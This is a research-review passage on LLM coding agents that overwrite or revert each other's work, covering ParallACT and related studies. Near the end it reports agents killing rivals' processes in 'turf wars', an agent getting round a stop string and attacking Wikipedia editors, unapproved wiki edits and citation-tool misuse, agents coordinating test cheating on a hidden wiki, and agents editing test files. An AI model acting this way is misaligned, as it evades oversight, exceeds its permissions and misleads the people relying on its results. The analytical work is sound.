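The agents did much better when they worked one after the other. When B's agent started from A's finished code, it produced a function that passed every test. Opus 4.8 solved this task in all eight arrangements where the agents took turns and in none where they worked simultaneously. All six open-weight combinations also succeeded when A handed off to B, but only one did when the agents worked simultaneously.

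A loop would be unlikely here even with more turns. Once the function satisfies both requests, neither agent has anything left to change.

### Working at the same time and taking turns

These are the joint success rates for the main arrangements, with the six open-weight combinations averaged:

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Open-weight, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, complementary |
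|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 60% | 86% | 72% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 19% | 57% | 53% |
| One hand-off (A, then B) | 54% | 60% | 77% | 71% |
| Four turns (A, B, A, B) | 50% | 52% | 80% | 70% |

The open-weight models faced some harder tasks than Opus 4.8 did. On the 50 contradictory tasks that all seven combinations attempted, a single open-weight agent given both requests succeeded 72% of the time on average, compared with 62% for Opus 4.8.

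Agents working simultaneously had separate copies of the project, so the drop from 62% to 16% doesn't come from them undoing each other's edits. The researchers combined the copies in three different ways and counted the task as solved if any combined version worked. In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, both halves passed their own tests but no combined version passed. Git reported a conflict in 98% of those cases, so a programmer would at least have known something was wrong.

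Agents' combined work often failed even when each agent did its own part well. When Mediratta and colleagues gave each Opus 4.8 agent the tests for its own request, each request passed separately 98% of the time, but both passed together only 38% of the time. A single agent given both requests and both sets of tests succeeded 98% of the time. Telling the agents about each other, or letting them exchange messages, closed only a small part of the gap.

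Overwriting becomes possible when the agents take turns on one copy. A single hand-off still worked nearly as well as one agent with both requests, and cost Opus 4.8 about 1.18 times as much on contradictory tasks. (The researchers measured cost by the amount of text the models read and wrote, weighted roughly by price.)

Two more turns raised the cost to 1.88 times that of the single agent, with no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 50 contradictory tasks with four turns and 27 with two, a difference that could easily be chance. The extra turns appear to have hurt the open-weight models, whose joint success fell from 60% to 52%. That drop was statistically significant when the six combinations were pooled, but in only one of them individually. If the agents had mainly used their second turns to repair damage, success should have risen.

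The order of the agents also mattered. Across the six open-weight combinations, the tests for request B passed an average of about 77% of the time when B's agent went second, but only 55% when it went first. For request A, the figures were 73% and 70%. One possible reason is that many of the original requests involve rewriting code, as in the Ansible example, while the added ones are often small extensions that a rewrite can wipe out.

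The clearest case was Qwen in Codex. With one hand-off from B to A, request B passed 48% of the time. Both agents then had another turn, which gave B's agent a chance to fix its work before A's agent went last. After those turns, request B passed only 36% of the time, compared with 84% for request A.

### How much damage overwrites do

Mediratta and colleagues count a hand-off as an overwrite if the agent taking over deletes half or more of the lines that the other agent had just written. By this measure, 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks were overwrites, compared with 5% on complementary ones. Of the lines the first agent added, 79% remained at the end on contradictory tasks and 95% on complementary tasks. Overwrites were more common in runs where the agents could read the edit history, and the 23% includes those runs.

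The damage fell almost entirely on the first agent's request:

| Contradictory tasks with one hand-off | With an overwrite | Without an overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's request passes | 37% | 73% |
| Both requests pass | 26% | 55% |

The second agent's own request passed about as often either way, so an agent that checked only its own work would have seen no sign of the problem, and neither would the person who gave it the task.

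An overwrite doesn't always destroy what the first agent achieved. The researchers compared the exact text of lines, so renaming a variable counts as removing every line that contains it. This helps explain why the first request still passed in 37% of the overwritten runs. The measure can also miss damage, because an agent can leave a line in place but disable it by changing something else.

Overwrites account for only a small share of the failures. Joint success for Opus 4.8 averaged 50% over the four versions of the single hand-off (either agent first, with or without the edit history). If the overwritten runs had succeeded as often as the others, the average would have been 55%. Even that difference may overstate the effect of overwrites, since tasks whose two requests are hard to separate probably lead to more overwrites and more failures of other kinds. Many of the remaining failures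 were presumably ordinary programming mistakes, because a single agent given both requests also failed 38% of the time.

### The first steps of a loop

A loop begins when one agent overwrites another's work, and it continues if the other agent restores that work. Mediratta and colleagues measured these restorations by counting "redos", four-turn sequences in which one agent removes at least three lines that the other added, and the other restores them on its next turn. Redos occurred in 15% of runs in which the agents couldn't see the edit history.

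Only two such sequences can occur in four turns, one started by each agent, so the experiment is too short to show whether agents that restored their lines once would have done so ten or a hundred times. The 23% average can't show this either, because the overwrites may be concentrated in a few tasks where the agents would make the same choice every time.

The tasks also differ from a bot fight in two ways that make a loop less likely. Both requests can be met, whereas no version of a link could satisfy both Mathbot and FrescoBot. From the second turn on, agents were also told that another agent had already worked on the project and that they should continue from there, but FrescoBot had no such notice about Mathbot.

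However, the researchers chose tasks in which the requests interfere with each other. They describe ParallACT as a way to measure how agents handle conflicts, and caution that it doesn't predict how often conflicts arise in practice. Two programmers on a large project usually work on different code.

### Agents that know they have a teammate

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same project, one each. Each agent knew about its teammate and could message it at any time. The agents worked on separate copies of the project, which the researchers then merged and tested. The 652 tasks came from 12 software libraries in four programming languages. The two features were always compatible, but their reference solutions conflicted in 77% of tasks.

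Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve the success rate.

The agents had separate copies, so neither could delete the other's work directly, but details got lost in the merge, for example when both agents wrote the same function in different ways. To find out why, the researchers read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other went on as if that work didn't exist. In one run, the first agent said which file it would change, and the second said exactly where it would insert its code. The first agent then wrote its part without allowing for the insertion, and the merge failed.

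On 46 tasks, the success rate fell as the number of agents grew, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks came from only three sets and were evidently much easier than the rest.

We would expect some decline if each extra agent also added a feature that had to work. Two features would have a 68.6% success rate if each worked 83% of the time independently. At that rate, three features would all work 57% of the time and four would all work 47%. The measured figures are well below this, so agents in larger groups probably did get in each other's way more.

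The models in ParallACT are newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025, but they still did much worse working simultaneously in pairs than alone. The tasks are too different to tell whether the gap is shrinking.

### Changes that work alone but not together

Two agents can also break a program without touching each other's lines. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. The first agent adds a temporary store of recent prices to make lookups faster, and changes the existing update function so that it clears the old price from the store. The second agent adds a way to update many prices at once, which writes only to the database. The two changes merge without a conflict. But if someone uses the bulk update to cut a price from 100 to 80, the program can still return 100 from the temporary store.

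This is a stale view, because the second agent wrote its code for a version of the program that no longer existed. Nobody reverted anything, and Git gives no warning.

Xia and colleagues measured such failures by running the same tests on each agent's change alone and on the two combined. They counted a failure as interference only if the test passed with either change alone. They got very different results from two sets of tasks based on Django, a widely used framework for building websites:

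| Tasks | Runs with interference |
|---|---|
| Constructed tasks, in which a script changed a function that the agent had to use | 105 of 108 (97%) |
| Pairs of real changes that Django's developers had accepted | 1 of 834 (0.1%) |

The high figure is almost inevitable because, in some of the constructed tasks, the script renamed a function while GPT-5.5 was writing code that used the old name, and the agent had no way to detect the change. Once the agent received an accurate description of the change, 82% of runs succeeded.

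The figure is low partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Django's developers had already reviewed the changes and probably removed any incompatibilities. Xia and colleagues also kept only the pairs whose original, human-written versions merged cleanly. In one typical batch, they rejected about 36% of the candidate pairs because the two changes conflicted in the text. Agents would have been most likely to overwrite each other in the rejected pairs.

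Interference between the real pairs had looked more common at first. The original procedure tested each change only against its own task's tests, but tested the combination against both tasks' tests. If one agent's change alone broke one of the other task's tests, the failure showed up only in the combination and looked like a clash. Some agents had also edited the test files. Nearly all the interference disappeared when the researchers discarded those edits and ran the same tests on each change and on the combination. A more careful count also removed most of the apparent conflict in Wikipedia's reverts.

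This work found interference in most of the constructed tasks but not in most of the real pairs, although Mediratta and colleagues summarise it as finding interference in the majority of tasks. Neither rate measures how often agents interfere with each other in ordinary work.

### Teams that share one set of files

Agents overwrite each other more directly when they all write to the same files while they work. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents a project with 20 small programming jobs, such as building a library of mathematical functions. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Some teams started with the jobs already divided up, and others had to divide the work themselves.

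In the teams that organised themselves, two or more agents often edited the same file at once, and some of their work disappeared without warning. Agents also replaced files that a teammate had written in an earlier round. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. Overwriting doesn't explain all of that difference, because agents in self-organised teams also started jobs before the ones they depended on were finished.

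Self-organised teams were often slower than one agent working alone, with a median of 0.88 times its speed. Teams with assigned jobs reached 1.36 times its speed.

The agents in each team destroyed each other's work even though they all had the same goal. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted each replacement separately, so one file that went back and forth four times would give the same count as four files replaced once each. We therefore can't tell whether any of these teams got into a loop.

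*S-Bus* (2026) tested agents on a shared data store instead of files. Four agents wrote to the same entry at the same time, under a rule that kept only the last write, and writes silently disappeared in all 20 trials. The rule makes this almost inevitable because one entry can't hold four different values, so it would probably happen with any four programs.

Experiments like this are rare. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026), current benchmarks don't test what happens when several agents use shared data at once. Shared documents are harder to study than code. Mediratta and colleagues studied only code because automatic tests can check whether a program meets both requests, and no similar test can reliably judge a jointly written report.

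### Longer runs and opposed goals

Some experiments have run for longer than four turns, though not with two agents editing the same files under different instructions. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs of systems in which an LLM repeatedly edits a program and the more successful versions are edited further. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added to a version were identical to lines it had deleted from one of that version's ancestors. When it restored a line, it usually did so about five rounds after deleting it.

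Counting restored lines applies the idea of an identity revert to single lines, and the results suggest that a model can repeatedly undo its own edits even without an opponent. The share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Part of that rise may be automatic, because each new line has more chances to match a deleted one as deleted lines accumulate. Some matches may also be short, common lines, which are weak evidence that the model reversed an edit.

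LLM agents have also alternated for longer in simple games. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of a game with two possible actions. When they couldn't communicate, 91.5% of the agents based on Qwen and 83.2% of those based on Granite, an IBM model, switched actions after every round.

The agents alternated between choices even in a game called Harmony, in which the players' interests coincide and neither gains by switching. In 591 of 600 Qwen pairs, both agents alternated from start to finish. Models can evidently settle into a two-step cycle and stay there, but each agent was changing its own choice, not undoing its partner's. An agent editing a file also has much more information, such as error messages and test results.

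The closest experiment on directly opposed goals in a live system used agents that weren't LLMs. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) ran two programs on a 5G mobile network with simulated radio links. The first protected one group of users from delays by raising that group's share of radio capacity. The second saved energy by lowering the network's total capacity whenever some of it was unused. Less capacity meant longer delays, so the first program raised the group's share again, which made more capacity look unused.

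Neither program caused these swings when it ran alone, and neither had any information about the other. The swings weren't perfectly regular. When the researchers put the network under load a second time, the total capacity moved again in three of five runs, by 2, 2 and 6 units out of 51. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang used simple fixed rules so they could attribute the swings to the programs' interaction rather than to the quality of either program's decisions. The result therefore resembles the loops between Kubernetes controllers, but an LLM agent in either role might behave differently.

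*Worse Together* (2026) studied LLM agents that each served a different user. Across four environments, they often did worse than a single coordinator that served everyone. The causes included agents that gradually stopped taking part and requests that never reached the right agent, so much of the trouble came from too little interaction rather than from fighting. But the paper cites a 2026 Anthropic report for the observation that agents with incompatible goals can readily escalate into a "turf war". ParallACT doesn't test incompatible goals, because all of its paired requests have a joint solution.

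## What changes when agents can or cannot see earlier reversals?

In the most direct test so far, LLM agents undid each other's work more often when they could see the edit history. We would expect the opposite, because the history should help an agent notice repeated reversals and then stop or ask a person what to do. Without it, the agent would treat each reversal as new and keep repeating itself.

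Evidence from Wikipedia's bots can't show whether this prediction holds for LLM agents, because the bots' rules ignored page histories. Human editors do read the histories, and the three-revert rule limits how often they may revert a page. An LLM agent can also read a history, but without such a rule its reaction depends on how it interprets that history.

### Showing agents the edit history

The turn-taking agents in ParallACT worked in four arrangements, with either one hand-off or four turns and either agent going first. Mediratta and colleagues ran each arrangement with and without the edit history. With the history, the instructions for an agent taking over also pointed to the Git log and suggested commands for finding out what the other agent had changed "and why". In both versions, the agents could not see each other's requests.

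The researchers expected the history to discourage repeated reversals, but it had the opposite effect:

| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-offs with an overwrite | 15% | 30% |
| Four-turn runs with a redo | 15% | 39% |
| Redos in which an agent used Git to bring back old code | 7% | 31% |

Mediratta and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' transcripts. Without the history, agents sometimes treated their predecessor's code as part of the existing program and extended it. With the history, they could see that another agent had just written it. They often compared it with their own request, found that it didn't fully meet it, and replaced it as a failed attempt at the same task. For example, an agent told to stop a test from failing might see that its predecessor had set a time limit to 30 seconds. It could easily conclude that the predecessor had been trying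 to fix the test but chose the wrong number.

The history also let agents restore old code with one command (`git checkout` or `git revert`). But this accounts for less than half of the increase in redos. Redos that used Git rose from about 1% of runs to 12%, while redos without it rose from 14% to 27%. Some of the agents that used Git would presumably have rewritten the code by hand if necessary.

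Redos were also more common than the overwrite rates would suggest. If each hand-off had an independent 30% chance of an overwrite, about 15% of four-turn runs would have two in a row, but 39% of runs had a redo. Part of the gap arises because a redo, by definition, needs only three restored lines. Another likely reason is that some tasks led to reversals much more often than others. In that case, the average overwrite rate would understate how long the worst exchanges could last.

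Mediratta and colleagues don't say which models these rates cover. They may cover only Claude Opus 4.8, since the surrounding analysis is about that model, which had 100 four-turn runs on contradictory tasks in each condition. The percentages are consistent with those numbers and would mean that agents used Git in 1 of 15 redos without the history and in 12 of 39 with it. In that case, the 7% in the table is a single run, and we don't know whether the other models reacted to the history in the same way.

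The researchers also don't say whether an agent's context still included its first turn when it began its second. It probably didn't, because they define a turn as one "agent invocation" and the instructions for later turns mention only another agent's work. Without that history, an agent wouldn't have known it had worked on the project before.

The experiment is also a limited test of what happens when agents see earlier reversals. After a single hand-off, the history contains only the predecessor's edits and no reversals. Even on the fourth turn, an agent could see at most two reversals. We can't tell what an agent would do if it found 41 reversals of the same line, which would be much harder to mistake for a failed attempt.

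### Last-mover advantage

Although overwrites doubled, joint success on contradictory tasks barely changed. With one hand-off, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 54% to 50% when A's agent started and from 50% to 46% when B's did. With four turns, it fell from 50% to 46% when A's agent started and from 54% to 52% when B's did. A drop of four points is only two tasks out of 50, so it could be chance. It is also about what we would expect from the extra overwrites. The success rate was 29 points lower in runs with an overwrite than in runs without one, so 15 more overwrites per 100 hand-offs should lower the overall rate by about four points.

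The history had a larger effect on which request survived. Mediratta and colleagues call this "last-mover advantage": on the same task, an agent's request passes its tests more often if that agent goes last. For Opus 4.8, the advantage was small without the history and large with it:

| Request | No history, its agent went earlier | No history, its agent went last | History, its agent went earlier | History, its agent went last |
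|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one hand-off | 74% | 76% | 64% | 80% |
| B, one hand-off | 66% | 74% | 62% | 80% |
| A, four turns | 72% | 76% | 58% | 78% |
| B, four turns | 74% | 74% | 66% | 76% |

On average, the last agent's request had a pass rate 3.5 points higher than the earlier agent's without the history and 16 points higher with it. Most of the change came from the earlier agent's request, whose pass rate fell by an average of 9 points, while the last agent's rose by 3.5. Joint success fell by only two to four points, but whoever made the earlier agent's request would notice the 9-point drop.

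Seeing the history raised the open-weight models' last-mover advantage only slightly, from about 14 points to about 16. Most of that advantage came from request B, which an agent working on request A could easily wipe out. With the history, these models' joint success fell from 60% to 53% when there was one hand-off from A to B, but rose by two or three points when there were four turns.

Qwen in Codex gained the most from seeing the history. When B's agent went first and the agents took four turns, request B passed 36% of the time without the history and 56% with it, and joint success rose from 31% to 54%. So a history can sometimes help agents preserve each other's work.

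When two bots keep reverting each other, the page reflects whichever ran last, which for Mathbot and FrescoBot was nearly always Mathbot. If two people's agents undo each other's work, each person could check the result right after their own agent's turn and believe the agent had succeeded.

### Four kinds of record

The edit history in ParallACT is only one kind of record an agent might have. Suppose the two agents that disagree over a time limit have each changed it twice, one raising it to 60 seconds for a test and the other lowering it to 30 for speed. The first agent now returns to the project.

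| What the agent can see | What it can learn from this |
|---|---|
| Only the current files | The limit is 30 and the test fails |
| Its own past work | It has already raised this limit twice |
| A log of everyone's edits | Another agent lowered the limit both times |
| A log with reasons | The other agent needs the program to respond faster |

An agent that sees only the current files would probably raise the limit again. If it can also see its own past work, it can tell that raising the limit doesn't last, but not why. If it can see the log of edits too, it can tell that another agent is undoing the change, and it might then stop or defend its change.

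The agent has a good chance of finding a solution that suits both requests, such as a separate time limit for the test, only if it knows the reasons behind them. If no such solution exists, knowing the reasons could at least help it report accurately how the requests conflict.

### Agents with no record

When ParallACT's agents took turns without the history, they apparently had no record at all, yet 15% of their four-turn runs had a redo. An agent that couldn't see its earlier lines wrote at least three of them again, word for word. The formula r / (1 − r), which assumes independent turns, is least reliable in this case.

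Models can also fall into a two-step cycle when nobody opposes them. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeatedly paraphrase a text for 15 rounds, seeing only the latest version each time. The versions soon began to alternate, each closely resembling the one from two rounds earlier.

The researchers scored this alternation from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every version exactly matches the one two rounds before it. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. Models also alternated when they polished a text or translated it back and forth. The alternation continued when four different models took turns, so two agents don't need to share a model to end up in such a cycle.

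The researchers then showed the model the previous version as well, and required the new one to differ from both. The models moved to a three-step cycle and could not stop, because the task always required another change. A model that had to avoid the ten most recent versions could still return to the eleventh. A record of earlier versions therefore helps an agent that shares files only if the agent's instructions allow it to leave the files alone.

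Agents can lose their record partway through a task if it outgrows their context. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes reports from around 2024 of agents that got stuck on minor problems for this reason, or asked the same question in every round. Opus 4.8 had room for a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) in ParallACT, so running out of space is now less of a problem within one session, but a new session can still start with no record.

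### Agents that see only their own past

An agent can repeat a failed move even when it can see its earlier attempts. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collected cases in which an agent had made the same failed move three or six times, and tested what it did next with those attempts in its context. Some agents recognised the repetition and tried something else, but others made the same move again.

More recent models have had this problem too. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 13, the agent kept trying invalid actions despite being told they didn't work. In 27, it had found the information it needed but failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight later.

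*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) suggests one reason. Its agents tried to open a puzzle box by moving joints in the right order. After a failed move, the box looked exactly as it had before, so nothing new prompted the agent to choose differently. Noise in the agents' perception was associated with fewer repeated sequences. An identity revert creates a similar problem because the returning agent finds exactly the same file as on its last visit. A log could help because it would be longer on each visit, even though the file was the same.

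But a record of failure can also make things worse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved performance considerably, but when reversals are far apart, this could remove the evidence that the agent had made the same edit before. Letting the model reason before it answers may work better, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that this removes the self-conditioning effect.

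Memory that lasts from one task to the next generally helps, but its form matters. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested three models on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated. Averaged across the nine combinations, agents succeeded on the following shares of new tasks:

| What the agent carried over from earlier tasks | Average success |
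|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Records of what it did and how it turned out | 53% |
| Lessons it had drawn from those records | 49% |
| Both records and lessons | 49% |

The title is a little misleading, since agents with any kind of memory did better on average than agents without it. But adding lessons to the raw records removed about a third of the benefit.

The researchers think an agent can keep relearning a wrong lesson from the record of its own actions. It acts on a mistaken rule, those actions are recorded, and it later infers the same rule from the record. Deleting the original rule may therefore not be enough. An agent in a reversion loop might similarly conclude that "this setting keeps breaking and needs restoring" and treat each restoration as further evidence.

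### Memory and retaliation

Agents that remember what others did to them may retaliate. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four games where players can cooperate or act selfishly, with up to 500 rounds per game. All the players in a game used the same model and were told to aim for the highest total reward over time. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

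More history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. One of the steepest declines was in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, cooperated at these rates:

| Past rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |

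This model cooperated most when it could see only the last one or two rounds. With no history, a player can't respond to cooperation. With a long history, a single defection stays visible for dozens of rounds and can keep provoking more defections.

The content of the history mattered more than its length. In one game, the researchers kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. A log of 40 reversals might have the opposite effect, because it would look like a long record of hostility even if neither agent had intended any.

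If reversals made an agent more determined to restore its own version, they would raise r and prolong the exchange. Reasoning seems to help with self-conditioning, but it may not help here. Models that reasoned step by step before each move often became less cooperative as the history grew, partly because they used more of their reasoning to list past defections.

This is only indirect evidence about shared files. Players in these games can gain by defecting, while an agent that restores its own code gains nothing from punishing anyone. The models were also fairly small or old, and some cooperated almost all the time regardless of how much they could see. In ParallACT, the agents' transcripts suggested misunderstanding rather than revenge.

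### Records that include the reasons

The best evidence that reasons help comes from a version of ParallACT in which each agent received the other's request word for word. The agents worked simultaneously on separate copies, could exchange messages, and were told to solve both requests together. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 56% of contradictory tasks, compared with 32% in the best arrangement where agents could exchange messages but knew only their own requests. A single agent with both requests did slightly better, at 62%. The open-weight models improved from 28% to 48% when each agent received the other's request.

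Knowing both requests helped the agents decide who would change what. They chose an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations, and merge conflicts fell from about two-thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew.

Mediratta and colleagues didn't test agents that took turns and also knew each other's requests. That setup would be the closest match to a log that gives reasons.

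A record of who is doing what can also prevent duplicate work. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave coding agents a shared log for claiming and dividing tasks. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use a shared context and a task queue to build on each other's findings. Duplicate work and reversals are different problems, but both can happen when an agent doesn't know what another has already done.

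For agents that work one after another, the most relevant study is *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang et al., 2026). In it, agents tried to repair code that another agent had broken while changing it. Some also received a reconstructed history that split the change into small steps, explained each step in a message, and indicated which step had probably caused the failure. With this history, the share of successful repairs rose from 27% to 31% for one model and from 31% to 36% for another. Of the six models tested, four improved, one stayed the same and one got slightly worse. The experiment can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the hint about the faulty step.

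In one case, an agent kept a command because it could read why another agent had added it. The command marked part of a file as processed, but it also erased data that the program still needed. In one attempt without the history, the repairing agent deleted the command, which fixed the original failure but broke three other tests. In an attempt with the history, the agent read the message explaining what the command was for and moved it to a point after the program had read the data. The command could then mark that part of the file as processed without erasing data the program still needed.

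Wrong reasons can be harmful, though. In another case, an agent had deleted some necessary line breaks, with a message describing them as "redundant". The repairing agent found the deletion and repeatedly proposed undoing it, but kept going back to the message and doubting itself until it ran out of steps. On another attempt with the same message, it had similar doubts but made the repair. Cyberbot II's edit summaries, which described deletions as rescues, could have misled an agent in the same way.

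Reasons can also go out of date. Many software projects have a file called AGENTS.md that describes, for coding agents, how the project should work. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what happens when that file no longer matches the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to fit the old instructions, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this way. Codex stopped doing so after the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the code.

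## Have loops between LLM agents been seen in real use?

The best-known accounts of LLM agents at work describe lost edits and a conversation that lasted nine days, but no case where two agents kept undoing each other's changes. However, the accounts are few and leave out many places where a loop could happen, such as companies' internal systems and code review by bots on GitHub. Loops are evidently possible, since an experiment at Anthropic produced something close to one.

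Three projects offer the most detail. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a team of coding agents at Anthropic, and *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes teams of them at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that exchanged messages with people and with each other.

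| | Compiler (Carlini) | Early coding team (Lin) | Conversation (Shapira and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Agents overwrote each other's fixes | Agents waited for each other, then avoided hard tasks | Two agents kept replying to each other |
| Number of agents | 16 | 20 in Lin's example | 2 |
| What they shared | A code repository | A codebase and a file of claimed tasks | A chat server |
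| How long it lasted | No figure; the whole project took two weeks | No figure | At least nine days |
| Cost | No separate figure; the whole project cost just under $20,000 | No figure | About 60,000 tokens |
| What ended it | A new testing program gave the agents different bugs to fix | Lin's team separated planning from coding | The agents' owner stepped in |

### Overwritten and duplicated work

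In early 2026, Carlini set 16 Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and then merged its changes into a shared one. This went well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different test. Then the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which was effectively one huge test. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

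This was duplicated work and accidental overwriting, not a reversion loop. The agents were all trying to fix the same bug, so any working fix would have met their goal. Carlini doesn't count the overwrites or mention any agent restoring its own fix after another had replaced it.

A second problem in the same project looks more like the start of a loop. Near the end, agents often broke an old feature when they added a new one. If repairing the old feature had then broken the new one, the agents could have gone back and forth indefinitely. Carlini added automatic tests to block changes that broke existing features, and doesn't report any such loop.

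Lin's agents at Cursor had equal status at first and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for each other to release claims. Lin's team then let the agents work without claims, but the agents made small, safe changes and left the hard problems alone. Lin describes the work as "churning for long periods of time without progress".

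Churning could include agents replacing each other's edits, and Lin says that too little structure results in conflicts and duplicated work. But Lin blames the lack of progress mainly on agents avoiding difficult tasks. Once some agents planned the work and others carried it out, hundreds could edit one codebase with few conflicts. In one test, they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

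### Endless conversations

Two agents can also get stuck without undoing anything. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, files and a chat server, and had 20 researchers try to make them misbehave over two weeks. One researcher told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days. (The paper describes the exchange as still going in one place and as stopped by the owner in another.)

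The instruction made an endless exchange likely, because every reply called for another. But the agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating with each other, rather than just repeating themselves. At the average price per token in Carlini's project, which used a different model, the whole conversation would have cost about 56 cents, too little for anyone to notice on the bill.

The idea for the test came from a false alarm. Two agents had seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. As with Xqbot and DarknessBot, the pattern looked like a conflict between programs until someone checked the cause.

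In another test, a researcher asked Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and keep monitoring whether the file went out of date. Ash wrote one small script to update the file and another to monitor it, started both with no stopping condition, and reported that the setup was complete. If two agents left scripts like these running with opposing rules, the scripts could keep undoing each other's changes long after the agents had finished, much like Wikipedia's bots.

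### Agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's experiment, the source of the phrase "turf war", deliberately gave agents conflicting tasks. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that the agents shared a computer system and had instructions to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. At first, nobody told them about each other. Within four hours of noticing each other, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and begun to fight, killing each other's running processes and getting stuck in "conflict loops".

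This case is the closest of these to a bot fight. Given the agents' tasks, apparently no version of the program would have satisfied all of them, which is one of the conditions for a loop. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) presents the experiments as examples of how tendencies in current models can lead to unexpected failures when many agents interact. The experiments can't show how often people accidentally give agents incompatible tasks.

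### LLM agents on Wikipedia and other wikis

LLM agents have had little chance to encounter each other on Wikipedia, although it is an obvious place to look for a repeat of the bot fights. TomWikiAssist, the agent that editors blocked in March 2026, ran on Claude and wrote about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, it started editing in the first week of March and volunteers flagged its work on 6 March. It therefore probably edited for days, not for weeks as it had suggested on its blog.

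The fight that followed was between the agent and people. An editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude-based agents stop, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor tried the string about a week later, but it failed, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then used its talk page to accuse the editor of incivility and harassment, and lost the right to edit that page too.

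On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings while making LLM-generated edits to various articles. It stopped editing, and Wikipedia blocked its account too.

The rules became stricter the next day. According to Reporters' Lab, the previous guideline had only banned using LLMs to write new articles from scratch, while the new one also covers existing articles. The new guideline was still in force in October, when IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) appeared. In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that AI agents could alert editors to niche news, but he ruled out letting them edit directly.

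An LLM agent that writes articles now breaks both this rule and the one requiring approval for bots, but editors still have to spot the agent. In a discussion that began in February, some editors pointed out that an LLM agent can edit at a human pace and volume, whereas older bots stood out because they edited so fast.

In October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits to its wikis by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that the edits weren't on pages that general readers see. Some edits appeared to be attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). Agents also left notes about their tasks in an online notepad that the foundation hosts, but the foundation found no sign that this led to coordination.

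A much larger case involved DseWiki, a little-used German wiki about programming that isn't part of Wikipedia. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits there over about two months, using the pages as a message board to help each other cheat on tests. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page. The activity later stopped abruptly, probably because OpenAI stepped in. The moderators and agents worked against each other, but the agents cooperated among themselves, so they had little reason to undo each other's edits.

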